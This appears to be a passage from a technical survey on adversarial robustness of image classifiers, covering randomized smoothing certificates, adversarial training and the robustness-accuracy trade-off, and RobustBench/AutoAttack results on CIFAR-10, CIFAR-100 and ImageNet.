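$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the votes. This is above one half until the image reaches the border, and any other base classifier leaves A with at least as many votes. No larger radius can follow from p alone, because the opponent's classifier is consistent with p and changes its vote just beyond the border.

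With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.23, although the noise has an effective radius of 5.5 on CIFAR-10. A perturbation of length 0.1 leaves the top label with at least 91% of the votes, and one of length 0.2 leaves it with at least 63%. The same formula gave only an estimate for ordinary networks, because it relied on the boundary being nearly flat, but it gives a guarantee for the vote because a flat boundary is the worst case.

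The true distance can be much larger than the certified radius. In a two-class version of the earlier example, the classifier is right within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong beyond that. Its noise error of 1% again gives a certified radius of 0.23, but the vote doesn't change until the image has moved about 1.4. Smoothing also makes this classifier less robust, since the base classifier withstands any perturbation shorter than 5.71. For a two-class linear base classifier, by contrast, Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing changes no predictions and that the certified radius is the exact distance to the boundary.

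The formula for the radius doesn't include the number of dimensions. Cohen and colleagues point out that images of higher resolution tolerate more noise, which allows a larger σ and a larger radius. For example, shrinking an image from 224 by 224 pixels to 56 by 56 by averaging cuts the noise per pixel to a quarter. The larger image can therefore tolerate four times the σ, but as a vector it is also four times as long, so its certified radius is no larger relative to its length.

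### How the number of samples limits the radius

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top label, then up to 100,000 fresh ones to count how often the classifier predicts that label. They use the count to calculate a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α, which they set to 0.1%. If the bound isn't above 1/2, the procedure abstains.

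Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound is only α^(1/n), so no certified radius can exceed

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

For σ = 0.1 and α = 0.1%, the radii are:

| Noisy copies | Radius if all agree | Radius if 99% agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 100,000 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

The cap rises very slowly with the number of copies. It is 3.8σ with 100,000 copies, while certifying a radius of 10σ, such as a radius of 1 at σ = 0.1, would take about 10²⁴. In practice, a larger radius therefore requires a larger σ. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies. *RRISE* (2026) is an attempt to certify new images with fewer runs of the network.

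Prediction without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds. The vote was correct on 65% of images and so close that the classifier abstained on 12%. An attacker can make abstentions common by perturbing images until the vote is nearly tied, even with perturbations slightly shorter than the certified radius.

### Certified error

The guarantee applies only to the vote, so someone who certifies the vote but then uses the base network alone has no guarantee. For example, the network might mislabel a clean CIFAR-10 image and everything within a distance of 1 from it. At σ = 0.1, almost every noisy copy lands well outside that region, so the vote can still be unanimous for the correct label.

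An unchanged prediction can also be wrong. If the vote mislabels an image, it may have a large certified radius for the wrong label. Certified error at radius ρ therefore counts an image as an error unless the procedure returns the correct label with a certified radius of at least ρ. It includes wrong labels, abstentions and correct labels with too small a radius. Since it comes from a proof, it is an upper bound on the robust error of the smoothed classifier. (Each certificate has a chance of at most 0.1% of being false, which hardly affects the total.)

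A low certified error requires a low standard error, but a small difference between the two is easy to achieve. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a constant classifier, whose predictions have an unlimited certified radius. On CIFAR-10, a classifier that always predicts "cat" has a standard error of 90% and the same certified error at every radius.

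Each certificate applies to a single image. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) uses errors on the training images to bound robust error over the whole data distribution. Its classifier takes a majority vote over random changes to both the image and the network's weights. The bound and the radius at which it holds both depend on how much each layer can stretch its input, so training includes a penalty intended to limit that stretching.

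### What a larger σ costs

Cohen and colleagues trained a separate base network on noisy images for each σ. They certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 500 ImageNet images, with these results:

| Dataset | σ | Standard error | Certified error at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 17% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 23% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
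| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 34% | 57% | 78% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 53% | 66% | 78% | 86% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 33% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 43% | 54% | 63% | 71% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 56% | 62% | 67% | 74% |

The entries of 100% come from the sampling cap, so they are not evidence that an attack would succeed. At σ = 0.25, for instance, 100,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.95.

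Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 adds 30 points to the standard error on CIFAR-10 and 23 on ImageNet. At σ = 1.00 the typical noise on each colour value is as large as the value's whole range, so very little of the picture is left for the base network to use. A larger σ sometimes raises standard error without lowering certified error. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, certified error is 78% at both σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00, but standard error is 19 points higher at σ = 1.00. The error gap is at most 25 points at σ = 1.00, compared with 44 at σ = 0.50, only because the classifier gets more unperturbed images wrong.

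The best σ also varies between images, but the theorem no longer applies if σ is chosen separately for each image, because an attacker who changes the image might also change σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this by choosing σ with a second smoothed classifier and certifying that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii.

Their adaptive method did better than an earlier one at most radii, but it did not consistently beat a fixed σ. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive classifier had a certified error of 54.7% at radius 0.5 and 82.2% at radius 1.25. A classifier with a fixed σ of 0.5 had certified errors of 50.5% and 80.5% at those radii and a lower standard error, even without the fine-tuning that the adaptive classifier received. The adaptive classifier was ahead at radius 1.75, which is beyond the largest radius that σ = 0.5 can certify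 with the 10,000 copies they used, but it certified only 8.8% of images at that radius, fewer than the constant classifier.

### Certified errors since 2019

Much of the progress since 2019 has come from base classifiers that handle noise better. One approach puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The combination is itself a base classifier, so the theorem still applies. Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, as the denoiser. The denoised images still differ from real ones. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier on noise chosen to make those differences as damaging as possible.

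Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, instead trained a single network to represent clean and noisy versions of an image similarly. It takes 1 minute 41 seconds to certify an ImageNet image using 100,000 noisy copies, while an earlier diffusion method took 52 minutes using 10,000.

The table gives certified errors at the best σ for each radius:

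| Dataset and radius | Cohen and colleagues | Lei and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 39% | 26.6% | 30.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 57% | 38.6% | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 78% | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 51% | 36.0% | 26% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 63% | 48.8% | 36% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 81% | 67.4% | 60% |

Standard errors have fallen too. The lowest that Lei and colleagues report are 16.4% on CIFAR-10 and 22.6% on ImageNet. Hedayatnia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier has a standard error of 24.8%. Their ImageNet classifier for radii 0.5 and 1.0 has a standard error of 21%, and the one for radius 2.0 has 32%, so larger noise still raises standard error by 11 points. At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, the error gap is therefore at most about 5 points, compared with 18 for the 2019 classifier.

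Hedayatnia and colleagues tested on only 100 ImageNet images, so each of their ImageNet figures has an uncertainty of four or five points. Their lead over Lei and colleagues at radius 0.5 is about twice the combined uncertainty of the two results. Progress at small radii on CIFAR-10 is also less clear than it appears from the table. Hedayatnia and colleagues list a certified error of 36.6% at radius 0.5 for SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that trains the base network on attacks against the vote. That is lower than either 2025 result, though Lei and colleagues give 46% for the same method.

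*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much lower errors for a different norm, ℓ1, which is the sum of the absolute changes. On CIFAR-10, the certified error is 15.7% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 23.9% at 3.0, where the best earlier method in the paper's comparison has 70.8%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table because an ℓ1 ball is smaller than an ℓ2 ball of the same radius. The method also uses a linear approximation of the network near each image, so the guarantee applies to the real network only if the certificate accounts for the approximation error.

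All the ℓ2 radii in the table are small compared with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12 on ImageNet. To certify a radius of 12 with 100,000 copies, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of a colour value. Smoothing with Gaussian noise therefore gives practically no guarantee against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 on ImageNet.

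## Adversarial training and its effect on each error

Adversarial training means training a classifier on perturbed images. On standard benchmarks, it greatly reduces robust error but usually raises standard error, and researchers disagree about whether that increase is avoidable.

### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower its average loss ℓ, usually cross-entropy, on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss within a radius ρ of each image:

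$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

At each training step, the algorithm approximates the inner maximum with an attack, running PGD on the current network to find a damaging perturbation for each image in a batch. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. With ten PGD steps, this takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

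When a network mislabels an image, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the average worst-case loss is 0.1, then at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14%, of the training images can be mislabeled under a perturbation within ρ. Lowering the worst-case loss therefore lowers this upper bound on robust error. But the bound holds only for the training images, and only if the attack finds the worst perturbation.

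*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) compared standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Adversarial training cut robust error, measured by PGD, from 99.2% to 54.2%, but raised standard error from 4.8% to 12.7%.

The rise in standard error is surprising because the objective also penalizes mistakes on unperturbed training images (the attacker may choose δ = 0), and training on more varied images usually helps a network.

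### A distribution where the two errors conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the increase in standard error may be unavoidable. They construct a distribution on which no classifier can have both errors near zero, however much data it learns from. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

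Take p = 95%, d = 3,072 and η = 3/√d, or 0.054. A single weak feature gives the right label only 52% of the time, but their average is almost always right. The attacker may change every feature by 2η, or 0.108, which is enough to give the weak features the mean that belongs to the other class. The errors are then:

| Classifier | Standard error | Robust error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign of the first feature | 5% | 5% |
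| Sign of the average of the weak features | 0.13% | 99.87% |
| Best use of all features | 0.05% | at least 99.4% |

The first feature is 1 or −1, and the attack can't change its sign, so the first classifier has the same error with and without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with standard error s has a robust error of at least 1 − s·p/(1 − p), which is 1 − 19s here because p = 0.95. A standard error of 1% therefore means a robust error of at least 81%, and one of 4% means at least 24%. Consider an image with label 1 whose first feature is correct, as it is for 95% of images. After the attack, it looks just like an image with label −1 whose first feature is wrong. Only 5% of unperturbed images have a wrong first feature, but a classifier with a very low standard error has to classify most of those correctly. It therefore wrongly predicts −1 for the attacked image.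 Predicting 1 instead would lower robust error by up to 19 points for each point it adds to standard error.

Tsipras and colleagues also compare ordinary and adversarial training for a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss on unlimited data, where η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 97.5%. They show that ordinary training gives a standard error below 1% and a robust error above 99%, while adversarial training makes both errors equal to 1 − p.

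This is the same mechanism as in the Gaussian example with one strong coordinate and 3,071 weak ones, where the best robust classifier used no feature smaller than the attacker's budget. If photographs contain many weak but useful features, adversarial training makes the network stop using them. The Gaussian example shows that such a conflict is possible, but it is not evidence that photographs have this structure.

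### A rise in standard error from limited data

Raghunathan and colleagues object that imperceptible perturbations don't change what a person sees, so humans are an example of a classifier with low standard error and low robust error. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore. Raghunathan and colleagues also show that adversarial training can raise standard error even when one function has zero standard error and zero robust error, because a finite training set isn't enough to identify that function.

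Their example is a linear regression with three inputs, where standard error means mean squared error. The only training point is (0, 0, 1). Many weight vectors fit it exactly, and the standard method picks the shortest, which gets the third weight right and sets the other two to zero. If the true first and second weights are 1 and 0, and the first and second inputs have variances 1 and 10, the standard error is 1, all of it from setting the first weight to zero.

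When the point (1, 1, 0) is added with target 1, the shortest weight vector that fits both points has first and second weights of 1/2. The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second is wrong, and the second input varies much more. The standard error rises to 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 10 = 2.75, even though the new target is correct. Perturbed training images constrain a fit in the same way. If the original and added points together span the whole space, they determine the true weights, so the added points do not raise the error.

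If this explanation is right, the increase in standard error from adversarial training should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 subsets ranging from 1,250 images to the full 50,000 and found that it did. On the full set, adversarial training with a perturbation radius of 2/255 gave a standard error of 7.3%, compared with 5.4% for ordinary training. At 1/255 the difference was half a percentage point. They used such small radii because their network was too small to fit perturbations of 8/255, the usual radius, so the trend at that radius is unknown.

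Tsipras and colleagues found instead that adversarial training lowered standard error when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and raised it only as they added data. Both trends can occur on a single curve as the training set grows. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, concurrent theoretical work by Min and colleagues found that for weak attackers the increase in standard error first grows with the size of the training set and then shrinks to zero, while for strong attackers it persists even with unlimited data.

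If limited data is the cause, unlabelled images should help. Robust self-training first trains an ordinary network on the labelled images and uses it to label many more. It then trains a second network adversarially on both sets. For linear regression without label noise, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that with unlimited unlabelled data the result has a standard error no higher than the ordinary fit's, and a robust error equal to its standard error. On CIFAR-10 they used 500,000 unlabelled images, with these results at 8/255:

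| Training method | Standard error | Robust error (PGD) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 4.8% | 99.2% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 3.6% | 99.7% |
| Adversarial | 12.7% | 54.2% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 8.2% | 41.5% |
| TRADES | 16.0% | 44.6% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 10.3% | 36.9% |

TRADES is the method of Zhang and colleagues, which adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for predictions that change within the radius.

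The unlabelled images lowered both standard and robust error for both robust methods, which could not happen under a strict trade-off between the two errors. But they also helped the ordinary network. When ordinary and adversarial training both use the images, adversarial training adds 4.6 points of standard error, compared with 7.9 when neither does. Limited data therefore explains part of the increase at this radius. The rest could come from still having too few images, mistakes in the automatic labels, or a real conflict between reducing standard error and reducing robust error.

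### Perturbations that change the correct label

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, argue that the apparent conflict comes from counting the wrong perturbations. If a perturbation changes the correct label, a classifier shouldn't lose marks for changing its answer. They judge correctness by a reference classifier, such as a person, and count a perturbation only if three conditions hold:

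- The classifier agrees with the reference on the original image.
- The reference gives the original and the perturbed image the same label.
- The classifier gives the perturbed image a different label.

With this definition, Suggala and colleagues prove that there is no trade-off if the reference always assigns the most probable label. A classifier identical to that reference has the lowest possible standard error, and its adversarial error is zero because its labels always match the reference's. In the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, the attack changes the most probable label of almost every image, so almost none of those perturbations would count, and the classifier that makes the best use of all features would have no adversarial error.

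The choice of reference matters, though, because a person who looked only at the first feature would give the attacked images their original labels, and every successful attack would again count as an error. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off returns when the reference doesn't choose the most probable label.

They also examine the usual definition, which keeps the original label. Under it, there is no conflict if the most probable label never changes within ρ of an image. If it does change for a noticeable share of images, putting enough weight on robustness raises standard error above the lowest possible. They tested this with points spread evenly over two squares of side 2, whose nearest edges were 2 apart. Each square had its own majority label, carried by 70% of its points. Linear classifiers trained for robustness kept the lowest possible standard error, 30%, up to an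 ℓ∞ radius of 1, half the distance between the squares, so noisy labels alone don't create a conflict. At larger radii, standard error could rise.

For CIFAR-10, the objection is strongest at large radii. Suggala and colleagues cite user studies in which larger perturbations than usual, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 (about 26/255), could change the label people gave. At 8/255, nearly all successful attacks should count under either definition. The objection is a good answer to the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, but it doesn't explain the eight-point rise in standard error at 8/255.

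Even when a single classifier can minimize both standard and robust error, ordinary training may not find it. If the images vary in only some dimensions, the weights on the other dimensions have no effect on standard error, so ordinary training leaves them at their random starting values, and an attacker can exploit them. Suggala and colleagues prove that gradient descent can end at a classifier with the lowest possible standard error and an adversarial error of at least 95%. Adversarial training could remove those weights without raising standard error. Conversely, *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives examples in which several classifiers share the lowest possible robust error but have different standard errors, so choosing the one with the lowest standard error could limit how much accuracy is lost for robustness.

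### The distance between image classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tried to settle whether a conflict exists for real images by measuring how far apart the classes are. For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, in the ℓ∞ norm. The smallest such distances were:

| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Usual radius |
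| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

They left out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images from the last two datasets.

If every pair of images with different labels is at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class makes no errors at radius r. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it closer to its own class than to any other. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual radius of 8/255. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, and that the construction of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't apply because its classes overlap.

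However, a finite sample can look well separated even when no classifier for its distribution has both errors near zero. If we drew 50,000 images from the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, with 3,072 weak features, the closest two images with different labels would typically be about 3.8 apart, which is 35 times the attacker's budget of 0.108. In CIFAR-10, the closest such pair is only seven times the usual radius apart. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee a perfect classifier for the whole distribution, but they do show that no near-identical images with different labels force errors on these test sets.

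Human vision is better evidence that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but a network may not be able to learn one from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) illustrates this with a family of problems in which some classifier always has zero robust error. A simple algorithm always finds a linear classifier with zero standard error, because the sign of one coordinate gives the label, but this doesn't provide a way to learn the robust classifier.

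### When adversarial training raises robust error

Adversarial training can even raise robust error, which it is meant to lower. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) found this in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, using small training sets and "directed attacks". These attacks remove information about the class but leave the object recognisable, for example by covering part of it.

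They first prove the effect for a linear classifier. The first coordinate of each image is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and all other coordinates are Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The attacker can change only the first coordinate, by less than r/2, so its sign still gives the label. There are fewer training images than dimensions, so a classifier can separate the training images using the noise alone.

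Adversarial training treats every training image as though its first coordinate were closer to zero. This makes the signal look weaker relative to the noise, so the classifier relies more on noise. Clarysse and colleagues prove that robust error rises steadily with the training radius as a result. With r = 12, 1,000 dimensions, 50 training images and an attack of size 4, their formula gives a robust error below 1% for ordinary training and about 18% for adversarial training at radius 4.

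Clarysse and colleagues then tested networks on two image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could place a black 2-by-2-pixel square anywhere in the image. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training when the training subset was small, and a lower one when it was large. They measured robust error exactly, by trying every position of the square, so a weak attack can't explain the result.

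The other dataset, Waterbirds, consists of pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto random backgrounds, and the attacker could brighten or darken the bird by up to 0.3. With 20 training images and training stopped at the best point, robust error averaged 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training. After adversarial training, the network changed its answer under attack slightly less often, but its standard error rose enough to outweigh this benefit. With more than about 200 images, adversarial training helped.

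Stronger attacks during training made the results worse in these small-sample experiments, contrary to the usual advice. This doesn't hold in the ordinary ℓ∞ setting with all of CIFAR-10, where adversarial training cut robust error by 45 points. The finding matters most to someone who has a few dozen labelled images and is worried about stickers, shadows or blur.

### Robust error on training and test images

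An adversarially trained network often has a much lower robust error on its training images than on new ones. This difference, which researchers call the robust generalization gap, is separate from the error gap. Yang and colleagues' results for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031 include both:

| | Training images | Test images | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard error | 0.2% | 16.5% | 16.3 points |
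| Robust error (PGD) | 6.6% | 56.5% | 49.9 points |
| Error gap | 6.4 points | 40.0 points | |

The robust generalization gap is 49.9 points, and the error gap on test images is 40.0 points. The network resists attacks on its training images, but much of that resistance doesn't transfer to test images.

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce this overfitting with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. For the strongest version of TRADES they tested, dropout cut the robust generalization gap from 42.7 to 26.5 points, but robust error on test images fell only from 51.4% to 47.7%. The gap narrowed mostly because robust error on the training images rose, so its size is a poor measure of progress.

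More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a lower bound on a version of this difference that uses squared loss instead of classification error. Let v be the average variance of the label given the image, which no function can predict. Let a be the loss on unperturbed training images, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the function, the most its output can change per unit of distance. The attacker can change the output by at most Lρ, so the robust loss on the training images is at most (√a + Lρ)². On new images, the loss is at least v even without an attack. Subtracting gives

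$$\text{robust test loss}-\text{robust training loss}\;\ge\;v-\big(\sqrt a+L\rho\big)^2$$

If v = 0.25, a = 0.01 and Lρ = 0.1, the difference is at least 0.21. A function that fits the training labels more closely than their noise allows, and that changes slowly enough, must therefore do worse against attacks on new images than on training images.

The bound is highest at ρ = 0, where it describes ordinary overfitting, so it doesn't show that attacks make overfitting worse. When labels are mostly clean, the bound is also uninformative unless the function is very smooth. If labels are 1 or −1 and 1% are flipped at random, v is about 0.04, and the bound is positive only when Lρ is below 0.2. A function that fits opposite labels on two images a distance s apart has L of at least 2/s. For a function that fits every label, the bound is therefore positive only if all training images with different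 labels are more than 10ρ apart.

More and colleagues use the bound to connect robust generalization with an earlier result that fitting n noisy labels in d dimensions requires L to grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d). For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is only 1.004, so the required growth is negligible.

Overfitting can increase robust error even when the labels contain no noise. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea et al., 2021) studies linear regression with exact labels and more dimensions than training points. The fitted weights are too small along the true direction and include components in irrelevant directions. Only the second error helps an attacker whose perturbations leave the true answer unchanged. A penalty on large weights increases the first error but reduces the second. Without an attack, both errors count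 equally, and it is best to fit the training data exactly. Under attack, the second error counts for more, so some penalty lowers the robust loss.

After removing ambiguous images, Donhauser and colleagues found a similar benefit from stopping training early in small networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 3s. In adversarially trained logistic regression, stopping early and penalizing large weights each lowered both standard and robust error. Some of the standard error that adversarial training adds may therefore come from fitting the perturbed training images too closely, which is easier to fix than a conflict in the data.

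## How large the gap is for the most robust published networks

Raghunathan and colleagues reduced robust error on CIFAR-10 to 36.9% in 2020 by using adversarial training and extra unlabelled images. The lowest robust error at the same radius, 8/255, is now 26.3%, according to RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained that network largely on synthetic images (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). Its standard error is 6.3%, so its error gap is 20 points, compared with 95 points for an ordinary network. How much these figures mean depends on how well the attacks search for errors and on whether a perturbation of 8/255 always leaves the true label unchanged.

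### How AutoAttack estimates robust error

Researchers used to choose the attacks for testing their own defences, and a weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* gives this as the reason for a common test, since there were more than 2,000 papers on robustness and it was unclear which methods worked. The maintainers therefore run AutoAttack on every network. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists AutoAttack's four component attacks.

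Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other raises a loss based on differences between the network's scores for the labels. The third attack, FAB, looks for the nearest point where the prediction changes. The fourth, Square Attack, alters random square patches of the image and keeps the alterations that help, so it needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the network labels it correctly and all four attacks fail. The usual ℓ∞ radius is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also has a ranking for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

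According to Talluri, AutoAttack's developers tested more than 50 published networks and found that robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had claimed in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. Four defences near the bottom of the CIFAR-10 ranking have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%.

But sometimes a better attack finds many more errors. The ranking therefore also lists the "best known" robust accuracy, which takes account of stronger attacks:

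| Network | Robust error, AutoAttack | Robust error, best known attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all (2020) | 81.5% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, stable neural ODE (2021) | 28.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse added to RaWideResNet-70-16 (2024) | 27.9% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse added to WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 24.7% | 26.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 57.33% | 57.34% |

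(A WideResNet is a common type of image network, and the two numbers in its name give its depth and width.)

The first four networks have unusual components that can interfere with gradients. RobustBench excludes some of the worst cases, such as networks that make random choices or run an optimization loop for each prediction, but these four met its conditions. The extra errors for the neural ODE came from perturbations made against the network it was built on. The last network in the table is an adversarially trained WideResNet without such components, and a newer attack succeeded on only one more image in 10,000 than AutoAttack did. So AutoAttack's estimate is probably close to the true robust error for networks of this kind, though no proof confirms it.

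*MeanSparse* (2024) shows how much this matters at the top of the ranking. The method adds an operator to an adversarially trained network that removes small variations of its internal features around their means. Under AutoAttack, this seemed to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28%, a new record. But the gradient is uninformative where the operator flattens a feature. When attackers calculated gradients with a smooth approximation of the operator, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's accuracy. The same happened with the two other CIFAR networks with such results, so the apparent gains came from a weaker attack.

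One network in the CIFAR-10 ranking has a robust error of at least 67.4% according to AutoAttack and at most 67.8% according to a proof. Its error gap of about 12 points is the smallest in the ranking, but its standard error is 55%.

### Scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

The table uses the best known attack where there is one. The CIFAR results for robust networks come from RobustBench as it stood on 2 and 3 April 2026. The ImageNet results and the ordinary CIFAR-100 network come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026). The gaps come from unrounded figures.

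| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard error | Robust error | Error gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 5.2% | 100% | 94.8 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 12.9% | 56.0% | 43.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 6.3% | 26.3% | 20.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MixedNUTS, 2024 | 4.8% | 30.3% | 25.5 points |
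| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 19.3% | not listed | |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Zekai Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 24.8% | 57.3% | 32.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | MixedNUTS, 2024 | 16.9% | 58.2% | 41.3 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary networks, median | 16.9% | not listed | |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L, 2024 | 21.2% | at least 37.9% | at least 16.7 points |

The ImageNet gap looks smaller than the CIFAR-10 gap, but it was measured at half the perturbation radius and with AutoAttack alone. *MeanSparse* claims to raise robust accuracy on ImageNet from 59.56% to 62.12%, but stronger attacks eliminated the method's gains on CIFAR, so the true robust error on ImageNet is probably at least 40%.

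In Bunzel's paper, a chart caption gives the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 64%, but the text gives 75.28%. The caption is wrong, because the full ranking contains ten networks whose robust accuracy nobody has reduced below 67%. The 75.28% is MeanSparse's result under AutoAttack, and the highest score that nobody has reduced is 73.71%.

These are the latest scores in the ranking, but they aren't recent. Bunzel found no network in it from after 2024, and by February 2026 RobustBench's code repository had not changed in eleven months. Someone may have trained a more robust network since then without submitting it.

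MixedNUTS combines a robust network with an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 it has a lower standard error than the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 in the table and a robust error of only 30.3%. Its error gap is larger than the leading network's, partly because it makes fewer mistakes on unperturbed images. Someone who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer MixedNUTS.

Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come with more training images. Three entries in the ranking use the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16:

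| Added training images | Standard error | Robust error | Error gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (2020) | 14.7% | 42.9% | 28.2 points |
| 100 million synthetic (2021) | 11.3% | 33.9% | 22.6 points |
| 50 million synthetic, from a better generator (2023) | 6.8% | 29.3% | 22.6 points |

Between 2021 and 2023, the standard and robust error of the most robust published network both fell by about 4.5 points, so the gap between them stayed the same. That both errors fell supports the view that limited data causes much of the accuracy loss from adversarial training, but the training methods also changed, so the additional images may not account for all of the improvement.

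The gap is much smaller under the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. A MeanSparse network has a standard error of 4.5% and a robust error of at least 12.7%, measured with AutoAttack. The lowest certified errors for randomized smoothing at this radius are around 37%. The 12.7% and 37% figures describe different classifiers, but the difference is so large that proofs probably still fail to certify a lot of real robustness.

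### The accuracy cost compared with ordinary networks

The error gap doesn't show how much accuracy a network loses on unperturbed images because of adversarial training. Bunzel estimated this loss for 186 robust networks by comparing each one's accuracy on those images with that of ordinary networks.

One comparison uses the best ordinary network on the dataset. This exaggerates the cost of robustness, because the best ordinary network often has a better architecture. Another uses an ordinary network of the same architecture, with accuracies from standard software libraries and the papers that introduced the architectures. Only 90 of the robust networks had an exact match. For 94 others, Bunzel substituted a related architecture, such as WideResNet-40-8 for the much larger WideResNet-70-16, and two had no match. The average losses of accuracy, in percentage points, were:

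| Dataset and radius | Against the best ordinary network | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
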